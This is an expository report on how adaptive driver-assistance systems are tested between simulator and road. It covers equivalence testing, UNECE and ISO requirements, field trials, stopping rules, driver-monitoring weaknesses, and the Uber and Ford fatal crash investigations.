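The weaving results in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* are too imprecise to show that the simulator matches the road. On average, weaving was 0.7 centimetres greater in the simulator. The paper treats this non-significant difference (p = 0.71) as support for absolute validity, but the 90% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, is roughly −2.4 to +3.7 centimetres. The higher dose increased weaving on the road by only 2.5 centimetres, so the simulator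 could match the road or be off by more than the drug's whole effect.

A bridging study is designed to test how far simulator results carry over to the road. The same people drive with the same software in a simulator and in a real car, with half of them starting in each. Before anyone drives, the researchers write down what they will measure and the largest difference between simulator and road results they will accept. This tolerance should depend on the decision they have to make. For example, if adaptive alerts bring drivers' eyes back to the road 0.40 seconds sooner than fixed alerts in the simulator, and the developer wants to keep at least half of that benefit in a real car, the tolerance is 0.20 seconds.

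The researchers then use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two settings differ by more than the tolerance. To reject that assumption in both directions at the usual 5% level, they need the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the tolerance. Drug regulators use the same approach to check that a generic drug matches the original.

In this invented example, the benefit on the road turns out to be 0.32 seconds, so the difference is 0.08. If the difference varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.30 seconds, the 90% confidence interval is

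0.08 ± t × 0.30 / √n,

where n is the number of drivers and t is a statistical constant, about 1.7 for 40 drivers. The table shows what the two kinds of test would conclude from the same difference in studies of different sizes.

| Drivers | 90% confidence interval (seconds) | Usual test | Equivalence test, tolerance 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.08 to 0.24 | No significant difference | Not shown to be equivalent |
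| 40 | 0.00 to 0.16 | No significant difference | Equivalent |
| 160 | 0.04 to 0.12 | Significant difference | Equivalent |

With 12 drivers, the developer could use the usual test to claim a match, even though the benefit could be more than 0.20 seconds smaller on the road. With 160 drivers, the simulator would fail the same test because of a difference too small to matter here. The equivalence test is more useful in both cases, but only if the researchers set the tolerance in advance, since anyone can choose a passing tolerance after seeing the interval.

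Existing studies have used parts of this design. *Beyond Basics* describes one by Meuleners and Fraser, in which 47 drivers followed a set route on the road and in a simulator. The results gave early support for relative validity. For an adaptive assistant, researchers should also reset the driver model between the two settings so that it doesn't start the second with a profile from the first. They should also check whether the drivers who benefited most in the simulator benefit most in the car, since the average benefit can be the same in both even when individual drivers' benefits differ.

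The most direct test of whether the learning carries over to the road would be to let the assistant build a profile of each driver in the simulator, freeze it, and load it into the car. Each driver would then drive once with the profile and once with the standard settings, without knowing which was which. If the profile brought no improvement, the developer would know that the learning doesn't carry over, even if the assistant had performed well in the simulator.

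### What Annex 5 asks of simulation evidence

Carmakers can use simulation as part of their evidence when they apply for approval of a Level 2 system. In Annex 5 of UN Regulation 171, UNECE explains how they should show that the simulation is credible, mostly through recommendations. The table lists the main ones. The right-hand column, which is not part of the annex, gives what each could mean for a simulated driver.

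| What UNECE recommends | What it could mean for a simulated driver |
|---|---|
| State the simulation's purpose, assumptions and limits | Specify which drivers and states it represents, such as attentive or drowsy, and which kinds of help |
| Record where the data came from and how they shaped the model | Describe the people behind the data and whether they received alerts |
| Vary the inputs to find out which affect the result most | Vary how willing the driver is to heed alerts |
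| Compare the results with physical tests, using measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Compare its reactions with those of people in a real car |
| Estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins | Report results for the whole range of plausible drivers |

A sensitivity analysis of this kind would have been very informative for Bart and Homer. UNECE also suggests comparing different ways of modelling the same thing where possible. For a voice assistant, that could mean having several language models play the driver. This produced contradictory results in the navigation test by Zhu and colleagues.

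The manufacturer has to justify how large a gap between simulation and reality it accepts. The assessor can audit the documents and test the simulation. If the virtual results don't reproduce the physical ones well enough, the assessor can ask for tests to be repeated, and the manufacturer must explain the discrepancy. A model should get more scrutiny the more its results influence the assistance system and the more serious the consequences of an error could be.

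The annex is much less specific about drivers than about cars. It defines driver-in-the-loop testing, in which a person typically uses a driving simulator to test how people and automation interact. But its examples of models to validate are the environment (including interactions with other road users), the sensors and the vehicle, not the assisted driver. Its suggested measures, such as detection rates, speeds and the moment when braking begins, also mostly describe what the car does.

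UNECE says that validation should include every tool in the simulation and its relevant models, which should include the simulated driver if a manufacturer's evidence depends on one. But without an example or a suggested measure, the manufacturer and the authority have to work out for themselves what a valid simulated driver is. A manufacturer could document its cameras and brakes in great detail and include very little about whether real people would respond to the alerts.

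UNECE also recommends storing every version of the simulation used for certification and tracing each result to the version that produced it. If a model involves chance, its runs should still be exactly repeatable. For an adaptive assistant, the record would need to include the learned profile as well as the software version.

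## Which tests come between the simulator and the first customers, and who can stop them?

Before an adaptive assistant leaves the simulator, its developer needs a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the assistant could hurt somebody so that later tests can check for them. For an assistant that gives alerts, the risk that it misjudges a distracted driver and withholds an alert that would have prevented a crash into the car in front should be near the top of the list.

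### One withheld alert, three kinds of cause

Three documents from the international standards body ISO address different causes of hazards. As ISO (2022) explains, ISO 26262 covers hazards that come from faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but whose specification or performance isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for parts of a car that use machine learning.

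| Why the assistant withheld the alert | Document | How to look for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault loaded another family member's profile | ISO 26262 | Swap and corrupt profiles on purpose |
| The driver ignored three false alerts, and the assistant concluded that alerts were useless | ISO 21448 | Simulate drivers who receive false alerts, then check for the pattern in road trials |
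| The network that judges attention had trained on too few people with dark glasses | ISO/PAS 8800 | Examine the training data and score each group of drivers separately |

The mistake about false alerts is hard to find because no part has failed. The German report *Approval strategies for advanced driving assistance systems* describes the same problem in systems that misinterpret the traffic around them. An adaptive assistant can also misinterpret its driver.

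ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how likely people are to avoid it (controllability). The rating determines how strict the development process must be. It assumes the driver is fit to drive, but alerts are largely for drivers who have stopped paying attention. A developer should therefore assume a distracted driver when rating the hazard of a withheld alert, which gives a much worse rating.

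### Running silently in a real car

The developer can run the first drives in traffic in shadow mode, in which the assistant computes its decisions but neither acts nor alerts the driver. Two versions can run on the same drive, so the developer can compare them. Suppose reviewers watch video from 1,000 hours of driving and find 50 lapses that called for an alert. The invented figures below show what each version would have done.

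| | Fixed alerts | Adaptive alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses that would have triggered an alert | 42 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Alerts to a driver who was already attentive | 70 | 25 |

The adaptive version would have given drivers 45 fewer false alerts, but it would have missed at least seven lapses that the fixed version caught. The developer can watch each missed lapse and work out what the driver model got wrong.

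In shadow mode the driver hears no alerts, so the test can't show how anybody responds to them. The assistant also can't learn, rightly or wrongly, that its driver ignores alerts, so it could run for a thousand hours without making the mistake about false alerts. To look for that mistake, the developer has to start the silent drives with profiles from the simulator, including some that are wrong.

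### How many drivers have to cope?

On a closed track, the developer can create the hazard deliberately. An ordinary driver, busy with a task on the car's screen, approaches a soft dummy car while the assistant uses a profile that keeps it silent. The developer observes whether the driver still avoids the dummy, perhaps with help from the car's fixed warning. Each person can do this only once, because the dummy won't surprise them a second time. Even the first time, they know they are on a track and may expect a trick.

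ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the European carmakers' association, gives three ways to confirm controllability: a panel of experts from different disciplines, a test with people who don't know the system, or a direct recommendation from the development team. The team's own recommendation is the weakest check, because the people who would have to hold back the system also built it. The code doesn't cover systems that only warn, although it suggests its approach may be useful for them too. EUCAR, the carmakers' research organisation, has since published a code for automated driving (2022) that includes driver monitoring and differences between users.

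In tests with ordinary drivers, developers commonly require 20 out of 20 to succeed. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a paper from BMW, traces this rule to the code of practice and explains the statistics behind it. If only 85% of all drivers could succeed, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all would is 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%. If all 20 succeed, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 85% of all drivers would.

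| Share of drivers to be shown able to cope | Drivers needed if none fails | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testing 19 drivers would be enough to show that at least 85% of drivers can control a hazard. BMW's paper suggests that the rule requires 20 because it was based on a two-sided test, but that would normally need 23, so 20 may simply be a round number. It is also lenient, because developers use the rule to place hazards in a class that ISO 26262 reserves for those at least 90% of drivers can control, and showing 90% takes 29 drivers.

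The rule also rejects many good systems. If 95% of drivers can cope with a system, all 20 test drivers will succeed only 36% of the time. BMW's paper recommends testing 59 drivers and allowing up to four to fail, which still supports the claim that at least 85% of drivers can cope. The same system would pass that test 83% of the time.

The developer has to choose the number of drivers in advance. Suppose that, if one of the 20 fails, the developer adds ten more and accepts 29 successes out of 30. If only 85% of drivers can really cope, the chance of passing by luck then rises from 3.9% to 6.6%, above the usual 5% limit.

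The success rate among all drivers may also be lower than the rate in the sample. In tests of how distracting a display is, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA accepts 21 successes out of 24. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it shows only that at least about 71% of all drivers would succeed.

Showing that 99% of drivers can handle a situation is rarely practical, since 299 people would have to succeed in that one situation with one version of the system. BMW's paper recommends expert assessment instead. For an adaptive assistant, the choice of profile matters as much as the number of drivers. If 20 people succeed with a newly reset assistant, the test shows only that drivers can handle it on its first day. The developer should repeat the test with the most harmful profile that the assistant could plausibly learn.

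### Test drivers and the death in Tempe

Public roads add the traffic and weather that a track lacks, and developers can start testing there before the system is finished. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* proposes imitating a hands-free system on real roads early in development to study how it and the driver interact.

Trained test drivers are usually the first to drive with the assistant. They can't stand in for customers, because they know what to expect and the assistant would learn from their unusual alertness. Their main job is to keep the test safe, and the company has to check that they do.

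On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was meant to drive itself, but the operator had to supervise it, much as a driver must supervise a Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

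| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back its response for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
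| 0.02 | The operator started to steer |

The software changed its classification of the woman several times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also wouldn't brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't prevent. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference, although Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A developer of adaptive alerts would make a similar mistake by switching off the car's fixed warning because that warning interfered with the test.

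The operator was streaming a television programme and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching. Uber's training course lasted at least three weeks and included motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians, so lack of training doesn't explain what happened.

Supervision was much weaker. The car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, which should have prompted regular checks. Instead, about five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and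 Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. NTSB shares UNECE's concern that people supervise reliable automation less closely, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Few people could have stopped the tests before someone died. Uber's testing division had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations did that job too. Arizona didn't require an application to test with an operator on board, so no official had to approve the plan. By the time the governor suspended Uber's testing, eight days after the crash, Uber had already stopped on its own. The NTSB, which can recommend such changes but not order them, recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application showing how they will deal with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before the state issues a permit.

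Uber resumed testing that December with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph, and Volvo's safety systems on. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a separate camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, made the safety team independent of the developers, and let any employee request a halt. Most of these measures would suit tests of an adaptive assistant. The separate camera system is especially important because an assistant that may be misjudging the test driver can't be relied on to catch that driver's inattention.

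### Six weeks in a borrowed Honda

Ordinary drivers behave most naturally when they are alone in the car and have somewhere to go. The best historical model for testing an assistant this way is an American trial of crash warnings in 2009 and 2010. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report* (Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues, 2010) describes it in detail. The warnings didn't adapt to the driver. Drivers could change the volume or mute the warnings for up to six minutes, but couldn't change their timing.

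Before the main trial, the team tested the system on tracks and public roads, then ran a pilot trial of about three months and used the results to improve it. For the main trial, the team wrote to drivers chosen at random from Michigan's licence records. It excluded people with recent serious driving convictions and those who drove too little. Each participant watched a video, went for a practice drive with a researcher, and took home one of 16 Honda Accords with a 24-hour number to call.

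For the first 12 days, the system recorded data but gave no warnings. For the next 28 days, it warned drivers of likely collisions, sharp bends, lane drift and unsafe lane changes. The final data came from 108 drivers in three age groups, who covered 213,309 miles.

| Measure | Silent period | Active period |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per 100 miles | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| Average length of a departure | 1.98 seconds | 1.66 seconds |
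| Driving time one second or less behind the car in front | 21% | 24% |

Every driver had the silent period first, so getting used to the car could explain some of the change. But lane departures fell by more than half from one week to the next, just as the warnings began, which gradual familiarity wouldn't explain. Drivers also signalled more often when changing lanes, but they followed the car ahead slightly more closely. An adaptive cruise control that learned from the weeks with warnings might treat those shorter gaps as the driver's natural style.

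Drivers liked the lane warnings best. The warnings they rated lowest were also the ones most often wrong.

| Warning | Given per 100 miles | Invalid per 100 miles | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ahead | 0.40 | 0.22 | 55% |
| Sharp bend | 0.42 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Drifting out of lane | 7.00 | 0.43 | 6% |
| Unsafe lane change | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

To reduce false alarms from roadside objects, Sayer and colleagues suggest software that adjusts its warnings at places where drivers repeatedly fail to respond. This would be useful beside a harmless signpost, but at a dangerous junction the software could repeat the mistake of treating an ignored alert as an unnecessary one.

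Four weeks would also be far too short for an adaptive assistant to learn how one driver responds to valid collision warnings, because they are so rare. Assuming an even pace throughout the trial, the average participant drove about 1,400 miles in the four-week active period. Over that distance, a driver would get five or six collision warnings, of which only two or three would be valid.

The cars sent summary data after each trip, and researchers checked it almost every day. They found that the lane cameras were gradually tilting downwards because somebody had turned off automatic calibration, a fault drivers were unlikely to notice. In a trial of adaptive alerts, researchers should monitor the profiles in the same way and look for cars that have started giving unusually few alerts.

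The 2026 road studies of personalised assistance are far smaller. Xu and colleagues' study of cruise-control overrides had one driver, and Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues' wristband study had four. In both studies, the car did not act on what the software had learned. A trial on the American model would also need to compare adaptive alerts with fixed ones, because researchers might otherwise credit personalisation with a benefit that any alert would have brought. After the silent period, they could randomly assign half the drivers to each type of alert.

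### Consent, and the people who never gave it

An ethics board should review the plan before anyone drives. Participants need to know that an adaptive assistant will build a profile of them, that it may start giving them fewer alerts, and that they can leave the trial and have their profile deleted. The recordings can also include people who haven't signed a consent form. The American cars carried five cameras, including one that filmed the cabin, and saved sound from four seconds before each warning to eight seconds after it, so they could easily have recorded a passenger talking.

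During the silent period, one participant had a rear-end crash on a motorway in a car that could have given a collision warning if the trial hadn't silenced it. The trial's defence is that participants were no worse off than in an ordinary car without the system, and that nobody knew yet whether the warnings worked. That wouldn't justify switching off protection that drivers already have, so in a new EU car, a silent period should silence only the adaptive alerts and leave the required distraction warning on.

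Cyclists and other road users near a test car aren't told about the trial and can't agree to take part or withdraw, so researchers have to limit the extra risk to them. They should keep the standard warnings and automatic braking on, begin on simpler roads, and exclude any profile that failed on the track. The ethics board should also include someone responsible for considering people outside the car, because a board that looks only at volunteers could approve a trial that is safe for them but dangerous for cyclists.

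### Deciding in advance when to stop

A team should write its stopping rules before the trial starts, because after spending years on an assistant it will be tempted to explain away a week of bad results. Some events should pause the trial immediately, such as an injury or a near-crash in which the assistant withheld an alert from a distracted driver. For more common events, the team can set a numerical limit.

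Suppose that, based on the silent period, we expect five near-crashes a month across the whole fleet, and the rule is to pause after ten. If near-crashes occur independently, their monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these chances of a pause.

| True average per month | Chance of a pause in any month |
|---|---|
| 5, as expected | 3% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 15 | 93% |

The rule would probably catch a tripling within a month, but it would miss a doubling almost half the time. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. Even the current limit gives a harmless assistant about an 18% chance of at least one pause in six months. The team has to accept that risk beforehand, or it will be tempted to dismiss the first pause as bad luck.

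Fleet totals can also hide a system that works badly for one driver. To catch this, each car could run the fixed version in shadow mode alongside the adaptive one. If the adaptive version gave a driver fewer than half the alerts the fixed version would have given, the car would return to its standard settings until a researcher had watched the recordings. A few unnecessary resets would do little harm.

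Somebody outside the project should be able to enforce these rules. Medical trials often have an independent committee that sees the data as it comes in and can recommend stopping. The American warning trial had an independent evaluator, the Volpe Center, which received data every two to four weeks. But Volpe belonged to the government department paying for the trial, and its role as evaluator didn't in itself give it the power to halt the trial. For an adaptive assistant, the outside reviewer should be able to turn off the learning across the whole fleet without asking the project's manager.

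### Should customers do the testing?

Some developers release unfinished software to customers and use the customers' data to improve it. Tesla did this in the United States in 2020, when it gave selected owners a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which they still had to supervise.

The best argument for early release is scale. If 10,000 customers each drive 1,000 miles a month, they cover more distance in a day than the American volunteers did in the whole trial. That distance helps reveal rare events. Something that never happened in the volunteers' 213,309 miles could still happen about once every 71,000 miles on average. Customers also include people whom recruiters miss, and they keep their cars long enough for habits to change. If an assistant does halve lane departures, every month of further testing leaves drivers without that help.

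Customers who try unfinished driver assistance haven't had three weeks of training, and nobody checks whether they are watching the road. Uber selected, trained and paid its operators, but that wasn't enough without supervision. Cyclists and other people nearby haven't agreed to take part, though the customer may have accepted the terms on a screen. The data can also be misleading, because people who volunteer for unfinished software are unlikely to resemble later buyers, and without a comparison group the developer can't tell what the software changed.

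If a faulty release of adaptive software changes driver profiles so that thousands of cars withhold alerts, reinstalling the old software may not undo those changes. The developer also needs a copy of each profile from before the release.

The argument about scale is convincing for rare events, but it doesn't justify using customers to discover whether people can handle a known hazard. Developers can test that on a track without endangering other road users. They can also run the new version in shadow mode in the cars of customers who agree to share their data, which provides much of the scale without giving customers unfinished assistance. Shadow mode won't show how people respond to the alerts. Once developers have a reasonable answer from a volunteer trial, they can release the assistant to a small, randomly chosen group of willing customers, keep the fixed warnings on, and compare this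 group with willing customers who are still waiting.

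## Can the driver be relied on to supervise the assistant?

Studies on real roads suggest that drivers can't be relied on to supervise the assistant for long. They have to catch any mistakes an adaptive assistant still makes after testing, but they tend to watch less as they get used to assistance, and they learn to do just enough to pass the car's attention checks.

### Why better assistance gets less supervision

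A driver who watches a good assistant for an hour usually sees nothing go wrong. Watching is dull and seems pointless, so drivers let their minds wander or pick up their phones. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research in several industries showing that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. Drivers also learn which stretches of road the system handles well, and relax there. Some notice a hazard but do nothing because they expect the car to respond.

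A better assistant can therefore make driving less safe. Suppose one assistant needs its driver to step in ten times per 1,000 hours, and the driver misses 2% of those moments, or 0.2 per 1,000 hours. An improved version needs help only twice per 1,000 hours, but its more relaxed driver misses 15% of those moments, or 0.3 per 1,000 hours. These figures are invented, but any assistant that needs help a fifth as often is safer only if the share of missed moments grows less than fivefold.

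Adaptation could make drivers even less reliable as supervisors. In the simulator study by Schwager and colleagues, people overrode the car much less once it had learned their preferred speeds. Someone who overrides a car has noticed what it is doing, so drivers who have little reason to override may also watch the car less.

Some carmakers instead try to keep the driver involved through cooperative steering, which lets the driver make small corrections within the lane without switching the system off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reports that owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These figures are based on what owners said rather than on observed driving, and people who like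 steering may choose these cars. NTSB also cites research in which shared steering kept the car less precisely centred but improved drivers' engagement.

### A month with a Volvo or a Tesla

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab have run several studies in which volunteers drove an instrumented car for about a month. The oldest, from 2020, followed 20 people in Massachusetts as they got used to driver assistance, including Volvo's Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as they were at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

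According to Malay Mail (2024), a later Volvo study split 29 volunteers into three groups with different versions of the software. Two groups became more distracted over time. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. Ian Reagan, who worked on the study, couldn't say whether the software changes explained the differences between the groups. But some other evidence suggests that better steering matters. NTSB cites work by Reagan and colleagues (2025) in which drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with later systems than with earlier ones from the same maker. The later systems could steer for longer without a break.

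Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, looked more closely at how drivers learn. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and recorded 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention through the force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a message on the central screen telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car beeped, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

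| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road without unpleasant consequences. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Glances away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did time spent on things unrelated to driving. After a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

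The reminders were also a poor measure of attention. Where the video was clear enough to tell, about half of the first-stage reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, because a resting hand may not apply enough force. Drivers silenced 126 of the 3,858 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the central screen, where they appeared. The share of time drivers spent watching the road fell from 77% just before a first-stage reminder to 56% during it, then returned to 74%, so drivers were no more attentive afterwards.

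The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and all 14 were new to both the car and Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues also analysed behaviour only around alerts, so the study doesn't show how distracted drivers were over whole trips. Still, the combination of more first reminders and fewer escalations is hard to explain except as learning.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

There is little sign so far that assistance prevents enough crashes to make up for what might be an acceptable loss of attention. IIHS (2024) examined crash records for BMW and Nissan cars whose insurance data a sister institute had studied in 2021. According to NTSB, the study compared cars that could steer and control speed at the same time with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for headlights and other differences, the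 cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature".

The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* notes that newer systems may do better. Comparing whole vehicles also counts crashes that happened with the assistance off, which would hide part of any benefit or harm. In a more recent Motor1 interview, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, IIHS's Jermakian said that the institute still saw no benefit. None of this shows that partial automation causes crashes, but a developer can't assume that ordinary Level 2 assistance makes driving safer and then treat adaptation as an extra.

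Counts of crashes with the assistance on are even harder to interpret. NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other makers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of one fatal crash from an owners' forum two weeks after it happened. The counts therefore depend as much on how companies learn of crashes as on how safe their cars are.

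### How a car judges whether the driver is watching

Driver monitoring uses two main kinds of sensor. One detects the driver's hands by force or touch on the steering wheel. The other is a camera, usually near the steering column or dashboard, whose software estimates where the eyes or head are pointing. Ford's software sorts the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen and the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen, and runs a timer while the gaze is anywhere else.

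A camera checks a driver's attention much better than a wheel sensor does, but it tracks only the eyes and head. In the introduction to UN Regulation 171, UNECE accepts that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Drowsiness can also be hard to detect. The cars in NTSB's Ford investigation had a steering-based drowsiness warning that worked only when the driver was steering manually.

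UN Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The sequence below, from the regulation's original version, applies when a driver looks away and doesn't look back. The distances assume a steady 120 km/h.

| Latest time after looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Ask more insistently, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
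| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

A maker may skip a stage, and the car keeps steering and responding to the traffic it detects. The first request to put hands back on the wheel comes after they have been off it for five seconds, or up to ten if the car can confirm that the driver isn't looking away. A more insistent request follows within another ten seconds.

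The timer's weak point is that a driver can easily restart it. UNECE lets a car treat a driver as attentive again after they look back for as little as 0.2 seconds, if that is long enough for the situation. On the basic timer alone, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without triggering a request. UNECE requires makers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by demanding a longer look at the road. But it sets no figure, so the approval authority has to judge whether the maker's solution is good enough.

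Later amendments have given the assistance more freedom. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the first series of amendments allows carmakers to leave out the hands-on request and lets the car start manoeuvres itself. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that allow such manoeuvres with hands off on motorways and with hands on elsewhere, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). Norway's representative welcomed improvements to driver monitoring but had reservations about the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A draft from March 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would change what counts as looking at the road and when a car may withhold a hands-on request. The summaries mention no new time limits for looking away, although the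 car depends more on its camera when there is no hands-on request.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free Fords

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways while a camera monitors the driver. The NTSB investigated two crashes in which 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash.

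In San Antonio, on 24 February 2024, the Ford hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane at about 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen three times, for four seconds in total and never more than 1.6 seconds at a time. After each look he glanced back at the road for 0.4 seconds or less, which reset Ford's five-second timer. The monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

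He had also received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although the first long glance it counts must have begun slightly before that period. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test and safety-rating programme, has a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must warn when the driver looks away for three seconds or when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within 30. The clock resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds.

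On NTSB's figures, the driver would have reached Euro NCAP's ten-second total by about eight seconds before the crash, when the Ford was some 270 metres from the Honda. But Ford's system gave its last alert at that same point, so the total alone would have changed little. The reset rule could have mattered more, because none of his three looks at the road in the last five seconds was close to two seconds long, so none would have reset the clock.

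The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, exposed a different weakness. The Ford was doing about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stopped cars, killing both of their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. Her car had given an eyes-off-road alert 26 seconds before the crash, but for the last five seconds the monitoring software recorded her as looking at the windscreen. A picture from the camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

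Investigators recreated the driver's position in another Mach-E and asked a volunteer to look at a phone held there. The software consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver, and could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so a driver could read a phone held there without setting off an alert.

Ford had designed the cars' cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but didn't respond, and Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to respond reliably in such conditions. Nothing on an ordinary trip would have shown the drivers that they were the only safeguard against hitting a stopped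 car.

NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars detect accumulated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also acknowledged that a camera was better than relying only on steering force. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and, according to KTVZ, noted that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is not very reassuring about supervision, because the monitoring apparently worked as Ford had designed it and still missed both drivers' inattention in the last five seconds.

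### The EU's compulsory distraction warning

The EU has required a distraction warning in new car models since 2024 and in every new car sold since July 2026. The warning system has to monitor the driver's gaze, whether or not the car is assisting. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reported when the rule took effect that it had made cabin cameras and sensors standard equipment in Europe. The underlying law, the General Safety Regulation (available on EUR-Lex), also covers drowsiness, with a system that assesses the driver's alertness "through vehicle systems analysis", which can include steering.

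At motorway speeds, the distraction warning must come within 3.5 seconds of the driver looking down, so a Level 2 driver reading a phone in their lap should get it before the request that UN Regulation 171 requires after five seconds. A phone held up against the windscreen may be outside the area the distraction rule covers.

The usual complaint about such warnings is that they sound when the driver is paying attention. Even an accurate camera could produce many false alarms, because dangerously long glances are rare. If a driver makes 1,000 glances, five of them too long, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten of the 15 warnings will be false. Nobody seems to have published a count of false alarms from the new EU systems, so it isn't clear how realistic this example is.

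The best available evidence on acceptance comes from American owners of Subarus with DriverFocus, which also watches the driver's eyes when the car isn't assisting. Claims Journal (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten of the surveyed owners who had it used it most or all of the time, and that a majority wanted it in their next car. This suggests that people can tolerate a camera-based warning. But Subaru's thresholds differ from the EU's, and the survey measured owners' opinions of the alerts, not whether the alerts were correct.

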